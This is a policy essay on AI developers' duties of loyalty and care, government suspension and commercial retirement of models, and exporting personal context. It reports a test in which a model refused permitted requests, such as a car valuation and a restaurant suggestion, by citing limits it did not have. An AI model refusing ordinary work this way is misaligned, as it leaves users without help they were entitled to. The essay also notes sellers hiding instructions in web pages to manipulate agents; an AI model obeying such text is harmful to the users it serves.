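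Suppose the cheaper flight includes a six-hour stopover and the user has not asked for the lowest price. Paying $60 more might well be worth it to her. According to Lange, the provider still breaches its duty if the commission influenced the recommendation. He compares the provider to a trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her beneficiaries cannot rely on her judgment.

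### What the law requires so far

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) reports that fiduciary duty did not extend to conversational AI as of July 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues reported in August that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents, and that most state laws covered narrow uses such as deepfakes and political advertising. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the 2024 AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues describe were about exaggerated marketing, not hidden conflicts of interest.

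The European Union's 2022 Data Governance Act requires data intermediaries, which help people control the use of data about them, to act in those people's best interests. Benthall and Shekman treat this as a new kind of fiduciary relationship, but the Act does not make the developer of an AI assistant a fiduciary.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create such a duty for agents that act on users' behalf. It would bind both the developer of the underlying model and the deployer. They propose four obligations:

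1. to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
2. not to steer users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests;
3. to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
4. to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would begin in regulated fields such as health care and finance, and would apply only within the task the user delegated. The proposal's example of steering is an agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper places with better reviews.

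The main federal bill on the subject is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. It would give users a right to have an AI agent act for them on large online platforms. In return, agents would have to meet what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls fiduciary-style duties, which users could not sign away. Warner published a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The firm described it that month as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

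The June draft sets out these duties in detail. An agent may not use someone's data for advertising, profiling or sale. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions, which the user can see. It also may not manage the user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this clause would not cover the flight commission, because the money goes to the provider and not to the software. Two neighbouring clauses probably would, since they forbid the agent from causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm or acting against her directions or reasonable expectations.

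The draft also deals with the problem of small losses. The FTC would enforce the act and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a provider that overcharged a million passengers by $60 each could be fined for a million violations. But the draft requires the agent to record only the actions it takes, not the options it rejects, so its records might show the $360 booking without the $300 flight it passed over.

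The draft covers agents that users authorise to deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers. It would not cover a chatbot that recommends the more expensive flight and leaves the user to book it, although she loses the same $60. But it treats anyone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, and requires them to register with the FTC before the agent can use the platforms' interfaces. People who run open-weight models at home would therefore have to register their agents too.

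Davis Wright Tremaine identifies gaps in the bill as introduced. Someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a much more expensive one than she expected, and the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. Sellers may also hide instructions in their web pages to manipulate agents, which could mislead an agent even if its provider is loyal to the user.

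In January 2026, six Nebraska state senators introduced LB 939, the *Saving Human Connection Act*. As introduced, the bill would, from 2028, bar companies that operate or distribute generative AI from processing data or designing human-like features in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. It would also require them to consider those interests when personalising content. Users could sue for between $100 and $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if greater.

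This comes close to a duty of loyalty, but its central term, "best interests", is vague. The bill defines them as the interests affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labour or attention. That definition identifies which interests count but gives a court no way to decide what serves them best. A duty only to "consider" those interests is weaker still.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for legislators to adapt, treats chatbots as products and avoids the language of loyalty. A company would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. It could not sell users' conversations or use them to choose or tailor advertisements, and it would need consent to train on them. Users could sue for $5,000 for each violation of these privacy rules.

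Specific prohibitions have an advantage over a general duty because nobody has to work out what the user's best interests are. The model bill defines "advertisement" so broadly that the term might even cover a recommendation made in return for commission. But a list cannot anticipate everything, and companies can look for profitable conduct that it leaves out. A legislature could combine the two approaches by banning the obvious abuses and using a duty of loyalty for the rest.

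In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care doesn't replace a duty of loyalty, because a company can take care over a product that serves the company's own interests. If Congress overrode state laws and imposed only a duty of care, users might end up with less protection from conflicts of interest.

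### Accepting the duties by contract

Companies can bind themselves by contract without waiting for a law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, proposes that they promise specific, observable conduct in their contracts. For example, a company might promise never to let a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. If the company broke this promise, a customer could sue for breach of contract without first proving that the company was a fiduciary. General statements of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, do not by themselves give customers that right.

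Greenwood found no such promises in the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 (Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, 2026). None of the terms expressly denied a fiduciary relationship, but all four left the user with most of the risk of relying on the product, through warnings about accuracy, warranty disclaimers and limits on liability. Google, for instance, capped its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees. Paying for a subscription did not materially change the position. OpenAI's and xAI's business terms expressly denied that the company was the customer's agent.

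Suppliers of legal software often agree to act as law firms' confidential agents, a role that AI companies avoid. They do this to win law firms as customers, because in the US, sharing what a client tells her lawyer with an outside company can destroy attorney-client privilege. Under this privilege, a court cannot normally force the client or the lawyer to reveal what the client said. Since *United States v. Kovel* in 1961, courts have extended the privilege to outsiders who act as the lawyer's agents and help her give advice.

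Consumer terms offer no such protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal defendant had used the public version of Claude on his own initiative to prepare material for his defence. The court held that the material was not privileged.

Greenwood concludes that disclaiming loyalty is a market choice, and that companies could sell loyal service to anyone at a higher price. But law firms can refuse to buy software that comes without a promise of loyalty, while individual consumers have much less bargaining power. A premium tier would also leave everyone who doesn't pay for it with the existing terms. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model faces a technical limit as well, because it can promise not to take commissions but cannot vouch for how the developer trained the model.

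Greenwood also tested whether a model would follow such duties. He wrote a sample contract and a file setting out what the user had authorised, including a $200 spending limit and a list of approved sellers. He put the main points of both into the instructions for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it 47 scenarios. Automated checks tested for particular conduct, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A second model, gpt-4o, then compared each response with a description of what a loyal agent should have done. gpt-4o-mini passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios.

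All seven failures were unnecessary refusals. The model wouldn't give the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, saying that valuations were outside its authority, and wouldn't recommend a restaurant, saying that it could deal only with approved sellers. The file restricted only what the agent could buy, so it was free to discuss both. Emphasising an agent's duties without firmly telling it to do its job may therefore produce an assistant that is loyal but unhelpful.

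The high scores are less informative than they look. A model that handled 80% of business scenarios correctly would pass all seven about a fifth of the time. The model got full marks for seeking confirmation, but cases with nothing to buy, such as the Honda, also counted as passes.

The automated check for conflicts of interest applied in only three of the 47 scenarios, and the model passed all three. In one, it recommended televisions without explicitly disclosing the affiliate relationships, as the scenario required. In another, Greenwood wanted the model to disclose a 5% referral commission on project-management software, but the model refused to help with the sign-up, so disclosure never came up.

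The test usefully shows how to turn legal duties into measurable conduct. It provides very little evidence about whether current models would resist a commission, and none about a company that wants its model to favour a sponsor, because Greenwood told the model to be loyal. A stronger experiment would give current models a commercial reason to be disloyal and compare their recommendations with and without it.

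### Would loyalty oblige a developer to assist misuse?

A lawyer owes her client loyalty but may not help him commit fraud. Erickson argues that an AI fiduciary could likewise refuse illegal or highly unethical requests. A developer bound by such a duty could still use refusals, classifiers, identity checks and suspensions.

The duties in the AI AGENT Act draft mostly restrict what an agent may do with a user's accounts and data, and do not require it to carry out every instruction. Under the draft, platforms could also cut off an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. Lange's duty of good faith allows a developer to change its model to prevent abuse, obey the law or protect third parties, but the developer must disclose the change, and safety must be the actual reason for it.

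Some lawful requests are risky for the user. If someone asks for advice on buying a vape, an AI acting as a fiduciary might refuse in order to protect her health. Erickson thinks it should usually explain the risks and answer, as a good adviser would, because it has no authority to make her decisions for her.

The hardest cases for a duty of loyalty are harmless requests that a developer blocks to protect other people, such as those in Claude Fable 5's safety margin. The block keeps a security professional from doing legitimate work in order to protect strangers, and a strict duty of loyalty forbids the developer from putting a third party's interests ahead of the user's.

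A fiduciary's duties arguably cover only what she has agreed to do, so a developer that openly offers help only within certain safety limits has not promised help beyond them. But a developer could abuse this reasoning by writing limits that protect its own business and calling them safety measures.

Fable 5's restriction on work to develop frontier language models shows why good faith is hard to judge. The rule might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and might also hinder competitors. A duty of candour would have required Anthropic to disclose the restriction from the start, not only after criticism. Whether the company also acted in good faith would depend on why it adopted the rule, and a reviewer would need internal records to find out.

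### Would care require more surveillance?

The duty of care is harder to reconcile with users' privacy. It includes a duty to investigate, so on Lange's account a developer that could detect a harmful pattern but doesn't look for it is already in breach. Someone who is gradually becoming delusional or dependent on a chatbot may notice nothing wrong in any single conversation, while the developer could see the change over several months. Lange acknowledges that a duty to know what users cannot see also gives the developer more power over them.

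Nebraska's bill would require some of this monitoring. Companies would have to verify ages, detect users who intend to harm themselves or others, and detect and prevent emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The bill would also bar them from collecting information that conflicts with users' best interests. A company can hardly detect dependence without analysing intimate conversations, and the bill gives no rule for when that analysis goes too far.

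Monitoring for misuse would not automatically detect gradual changes in a user's mental health. Fable 5's traffic is kept for 30 days by default, which is too short to reveal a change that takes months. A developer would have to keep conversations for longer or maintain a running assessment of each user. A running assessment requires storing less text, but it creates a record of people's mental health that thieves, insurers and courts might want.

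How closely a developer must monitor users depends on whether it is trying to improve the product or to rescue individuals. It could study a sample of consenting users to learn whether an update makes people more dependent, and then correct the model for everyone. But to intervene when a particular person is in danger, it has to monitor that person. Lange's measures include both monitoring across populations and procedures for intervening, so they would still involve some surveillance of individuals.

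He does allow a developer to choose a system that prevents it from seeing conversations, if the purpose is to protect privacy and not to avoid learning about harm. Users could then have a private assistant, but they would have to accept that the developer might not notice if the assistant was making them ill.

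## Can users be guaranteed continued access to a model?

A developer can be loyal to its users and still retire a model they rely on. Unlike people who have downloaded the weights, users of a hosted model need someone else to guarantee that it will stay available. The right guarantee depends on how they might lose access.

| How users lose access | Who decides | What could protect them |
|---|---|---|
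| The provider retires the model or raises its price | The provider | A contract that fixes the price and an end date, or a minimum notice period |
| The provider excludes a user or a region | The provider | A duty to serve everyone on reasonable terms, with exceptions for stated causes |
| The provider rations the model | The provider, within the limits of its hardware | Reserved capacity, or published rules for sharing a shortage |
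| A government orders a suspension | The government | A statute requiring notice, reasons and review by a court |

In 2026, users lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of a government order and to GPT-4o because of a commercial decision. A longer notice period would have helped GPT-4o users but not Fable 5 users.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy reportedly took his researchers' findings about Fable 5's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with a letter from the Commerce Department.

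The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

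Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's later tests supported this, but it was testing its own product, and the government had not publicly explained its concern.

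The order harmed people with no connection to the alleged danger. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that the order was meant to stop cyberattackers but had also hurt defenders.

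On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

The model's return came with conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Users therefore had no assurance of continued access.

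Anthropic also let subscribers on its main paid plans spend no more than half of their weekly usage limits on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they had to buy usage credits to use it. The government suspension, this cap and the extra charge all affected the same customers in under a month.

### Why a contract could not have prevented the suspension

Legion LegalTech had a contract with Anthropic, and its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But Legion sued the US government and did not make Anthropic a party to the case.

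A contract binds only its parties, and the Commerce Department was not one of them. A supplier also cannot lawfully keep a promise that a valid order forbids. Courts usually excuse the supplier in that situation, and many commercial contracts include a clause that expressly does the same. Even if a contract had required Anthropic to pay compensation, the payment would not have restored access to the model.

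Customers can still negotiate terms that reduce the harm of losing access, such as refunds, immediate warning and an automatic switch to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models. It also advised them to check, before switching models, whether the substitute met their data-handling rules and their promises to their own customers.

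### What a statutory process would change

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government can send one without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes the June 12 action as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

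It is unclear whether the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Fable 5 users never see its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract the technology through the model's answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because, under the department's own guidance, potential access is not a release.

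Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered it. Legion dropped its case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit did not settle the question.

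The lack of explanation also had precedent. Moloney (2025) had criticised the same bureau's blacklist of foreign companies, whose listings often lack transparency and face little judicial review.

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to review the security of AI models, with a specific power to act in emergencies. For an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Developers could challenge the decision in court. The remedy would have to match the danger:

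- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring;
- for a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, narrower access and more logging;
- for a dangerous capability behind weak safeguards, temporary restrictions;
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order.

Under this scheme, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic fixed the fault, if the company's account of what happened in June is right. If Sacks's account is right, the agency could still have ordered a suspension, and the 30-day deadline would not have shortened it because the actual controls lasted only 18 days. Users would have gained mainly because the agency would have had to choose a proportionate remedy and give reasons that a court could review.

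Advance notice is harder to promise when a model is suspended because of an unfixed weakness. Telling customers about the weakness may also alert attackers, and a week's notice would give them a week to exploit it. A statute could require advance notice of ordinary restrictions and a public explanation soon after emergency ones.

Anthropic does not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In its June 12 statement, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has its own interest in predictable rules rather than sudden letters, but its customers share that interest.

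Governments can also restrict access without issuing an order. Sobhan reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, a process its chief executive, Sam Altman, called not quite "optimal". A customer who loses access this way has no official decision to appeal. A statute would need to make agencies disclose such requests, or officials could avoid the new process by asking informally.

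### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model, which had a warm, people-pleasing style. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others whose workflows broke because they could no longer choose a model. OpenAI gave in and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

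On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that it had improved the personality of its newer models, that it wanted to focus on the models most people use, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. At that rate, 100,000 of every 100 million daily users were still choosing it.

Campaigners revived an old petition, which had over 13,000 signatures by February 2. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one supporter called GPT-4o a "professional writing partner" that had helped them recover from cognitive difficulties after a spinal cord injury. A smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a "Legacy Access" setting with no end date. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking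 public promises about the model's future and failing to give "plenty of notice". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

This time OpenAI went ahead and retired GPT-4o. Existing conversations stayed in users' accounts but continued with a newer model. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI also kept the model available to programmers through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software call a model. It plans to shut that version down on January 14, 2027, eleven months after ordinary subscribers lost access.

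People who sign petitions are not a representative sample of users, and these numbers don't measure how many suffered real harm. But the case shows how little a subscription guarantees. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for other customers when it removed the model for subscribers, so it could have offered them a longer transition. Public protest led to six more months of access in 2025 but no extension in 2026.

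### How much notice developers give

OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods for customers who use their APIs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent notice list the current terms. Cloud companies that sell access to models, including Microsoft and Google, set their own terms. Google's policy is in Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*.

| Provider | Notice or lifetime | Exceptions and limits |
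|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, and 3 months for specialised variants and image models | Perhaps 2 weeks for preview models; less for any model if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days; most current models also have a date, a year after launch, before which they will not retire | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set 18 months after launch; only existing customers can use the model after 12 months | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |
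| Google Cloud | The period in its terms of service | Covers only the services listed in those terms |

Anthropic promised more in late 2024, when an earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations* gave at least six months' notice for most models and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. In 2026, users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days' notice of its shutdown. Two months may be enough to change a model's name in a program, but it is a short time for a hospital or bank that must test the replacement before relying on it.

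OpenAI promises longer notice but does not always give it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API three months later. In August, it had already promised six months' notice for generally available models in *Deprecations*. The company's list of retirements gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice.

A customer who needs certainty should get the notice period written into the contract. Google includes one in its terms of service. OpenAI says developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its official shutdown, but an individual subscriber is unlikely to have that option.

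Customers who have adapted a hosted model lose that work when the model is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the model they came from. It is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. A promise of continued access needs to specify which features it covers, as well as which model.

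### Can the law oblige developers to serve everyone?

A common carrier is a business that must serve all members of the public on reasonable terms. Telephone companies, the usual example, could charge for calls and earn a profit, but could not choose who made lawful calls or what services others built on the network. vrypan (2026) argues in the blog post *LLMs should be common carriers* that AI models are becoming the same kind of infrastructure.

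The comparison with telephone companies is weakest on safety. A telephone company carries its customers' words, while an AI company's model writes the answer. The telephone network also works without anyone listening to calls, but an AI company's safety classifiers have to read the traffic. And a company required to serve all "lawful" requests could have to explain how to make a virus more infectious, because asking may break no law.

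Some proposals borrow only the ban on discrimination. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, starts from a conflict of interest. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning model providers from unjustly discriminating against such competitors in price, speed or quality.

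A ban on unjust discrimination would still let a provider refuse a dangerous request or an untrustworthy customer. It would not guarantee users continued access, because a provider that retires a model or halves the usage allowance for everyone treats all its customers alike. For example, the ban would not have helped people who wanted to keep GPT-4o.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects an argument often made for stronger regulation, that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Those who make this argument reason that training a model costs a lot while answering a question costs little, and that a company with more users can collect more data, improve its model and attract still more users. The events of June give the paper some support, since customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to Opus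 4.8 or GPT-5.5. But competition between models does little to help someone who has built her work around one of them.

The essential-facilities doctrine in antitrust law is another possible tool. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a US appeals court required a monopolist to share a facility if the monopolist controlled it, a competitor could not reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist had refused access, and providing access was feasible. With several developers selling comparable models, a claimant would struggle to prove that a monopolist controls the facility or that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it. The doctrine also protects competitors rather than consumers, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine.

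A government could instead pay for a model of its own. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for a research commons with public and philanthropic money, access to leading models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. It would mainly serve researchers, though a public body could run a similar service for everyone. Users would then depend on the public budget instead of a company's commercial plans. A public provider would also have to decide which requests to refuse, and the government could suspend its own service as easily as it suspended Anthropic's.

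### Do "right to compute" laws help?

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the earliest of the laws considered here. It allows government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Its definition of "computational resources" includes hardware, software, machine learning and services, so it probably covers hosted models.

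The right to compute binds only the state of Montana and its counties, cities and other subdivisions. Private parties' only duty under the act is to draw up a risk management policy if they use certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure. The act does not oblige any company to accept a customer or keep a model running. It expressly leaves federal law unchanged, so a Montanan could not have used it against the June 12 order. It also preserves intellectual property rights, so it gives nobody a claim to a developer's weights.

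Montana's law gives users narrow protection. If the state tried to ban residents from using a particular chatbot, they could demand that it justify the ban. Other legislatures have considered similar laws. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy group. One of New Hampshire's two proposals failed to become law in 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

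### Providers' objections

Providers have limited computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to switch and stops researchers from repeating old experiments. A model has to occupy expensive chips to answer promptly, even when few people are using it. If the law required developers to run every old model indefinitely, the cost would grow with each release, and users of the newer models would pay for it.

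This is a good argument against permanent access at the original price, but a weaker one against six months' notice or letting customers pay the full cost of keeping a model. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity suggests that companies can sell extended access. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point and has promised to preserve their weights in the meantime.

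Safety is a stronger reason to withdraw a model, because an old model may have a flaw that its developer cannot fix without changing the behaviour users value. GPT-4o's eagerness to please was part of its appeal, but it could also make the model a poor adviser to someone who needed to hear an objection. A right to keep using the unchanged model would preserve such flaws, so any guarantee of access needs an exception for safety. Developers should have to explain their reasons whenever they use the exception, since they could otherwise cite safety when retiring a model to save money.

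Companies also want the freedom to refuse customers and uses they object to. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A duty to allow every lawful use might have forced Anthropic to agree. Such a duty might limit the power of AI companies, but the most powerful customer to benefit from it could be a government.

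### Unconditional access or access with stated exceptions

An unconditional right would let anyone who pays use any model a developer offers, for any lawful purpose. A conditional right would let the developer exclude people for reasons stated in advance, such as fraud or attempted cyberattacks, and limit riskier capabilities to customers who pass further checks.

Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, is an example of tiered access. Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Similarly, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and recommends starting with Blue for most defensive work.

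Suppose a security tester and a ransomware gang both want Mythos 5. Under an unconditional right to access, both would get it, at least until someone proved the gang was breaking the law. Under a conditional right, both could use Fable 5 and apply for Mythos 5, and Anthropic could approve the tester after checking her employer and her authority to test the target systems. The gang couldn't get Mythos 5 just by opening an account, though it might still gain access with stolen credentials.

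| Safeguard | Unconditional access | Access with stated exceptions and tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Only for unlawful requests | Survive |
| Classifiers | Only for unlawful requests, so no safety margin | Survive, and can differ between tiers |
| Monitoring | Survives, but the developer can rarely act on what it finds | Survives |
| Identity checks and tiered access | The developer can identify customers but not turn them away | Survive |
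| Suspension of accounts | Largely lost | Survives, for the stated causes |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | Lost if the right covers an unchanged model | Survives, with notice except in emergencies |
| Custody of the weights | Survives, though distillation becomes harder to stop | Survives |

The conditional right is clearly better for models with dangerous capabilities because it keeps all seven safeguards. An unconditional right would disable most of them and leave the developer with little more than possession of the model file. The difference matters less for a model that can do little harm, and a near-universal right to use such a model would reduce safety only slightly.

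A conditional right to access promises very little, however, if the developer can exclude anyone for "misuse" and also decides what counts as misuse. The grounds for exclusion need to be specific enough for an outsider to check, and a user who loses access needs reasons and a way to appeal. Vetting also favours large, established organisations. When Mythos 5 began to return in June, US companies and agencies got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners four days later.

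Vetting does not protect users from an order like the one of June 12 either. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos 5, but the order applied to individual foreign nationals, including employees of American companies. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for its vetted partners on the same day it switched off Fable 5 for everyone else.

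## Can users take their personal context to another provider?

A user who loses access to one model can usually switch to another of similar ability, but the new assistant won't have the record of her projects, preferences and past conversations that her old one built up over months. If she can take this personal context with her, she loses much less by switching, and the developer can still keep its weights private.

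### What users can export today

Personal context has six layers:

- files and messages, meaning everything the user and the assistant have exchanged;
- saved memories, which are short notes such as "is vegetarian";
- instructions, such as "always answer in French";
- inferences, or conclusions the system has drawn from the rest, for example that the user is looking for a new job;
- tool connections, which let the assistant reach her email, calendar or other software;
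- unfinished work, meaning whatever an agent needs to resume a task, including its plan, its results so far and its reasons.

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*.

| Layer | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | In a ZIP file | In a ZIP file | Through Google Takeout |
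| Files | The export comes with a viewer that can preview files | Original uploads left out | Uploads and generated media |
| Saved memories | Not named on the export page, but the user can ask ChatGPT what it remembers | The user can copy them word for word | Not named on the export page |
| Instructions | The user can copy them by hand | The user can copy them by hand | Takeout includes Gems (customised versions of Gemini); the user can copy the rest |
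| Inferences | Partly visible in a summary | Visible if Claude has saved them as memories | Not named on the export page |
| Tool connections | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Unfinished agent work | Not named | Not named | Not named |

A Claude export may contain more than Anthropic's page lists. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, part of a proposal for a shared memory format, describes a February 2026 export that had separate files for memories and projects.

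The inferences a system makes about a user are the hardest part of their personal context to obtain. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary shown to users may omit some of what the system uses, so someone who copies the summary can't tell how much is missing.

Employees have fewer rights than individual subscribers. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise users can't export their own data, and members of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can do so only if the organisation's owner allows it.

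### How memory import works

*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced two import tools for Gemini on March 26, 2026. One transfers memories. The user pastes a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which writes a summary of the information it has about her. She then pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves the details for later conversations. The two companies don't have to cooperate, because the user copies the text herself.

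The other tool transfers whole conversations. The user downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the ZIP file, up to 5 gigabytes, to Gemini, where she can search her old chats and continue them. OpenAI doesn't offer this even between two of its own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, a user can use the exported file as a reference in a second account, but this won't recreate the chats.

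Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists both tools as available only to adults with personal accounts, and as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces them for British users, so the help page may be out of date about the UK.

Claude imports memories in much the same way, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a more demanding prompt, which instructs the old assistant to preserve the user's own words, leave nothing out and confirm whether the list is complete. Claude then extracts what it considers important. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

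Information can be lost at each step of the transfer. The old assistant may not consult everything it has stored, it may shorten what it finds, and the new assistant may discard part of the result. Suppose a user once wrote that she was avoiding sugar until a blood test in April. If the old assistant saved only "avoids sugar", the new one will still suggest sugar-free recipes in June. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) complains that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

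### Tests of memory transfer between models

The best controlled evidence comes from *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026). The study used 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so a model could answer only from memory. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into stored memories. Each model then answered questions using its own memories and the other's.

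| Form of memory | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in ordinary prose | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Facts in a fixed format | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

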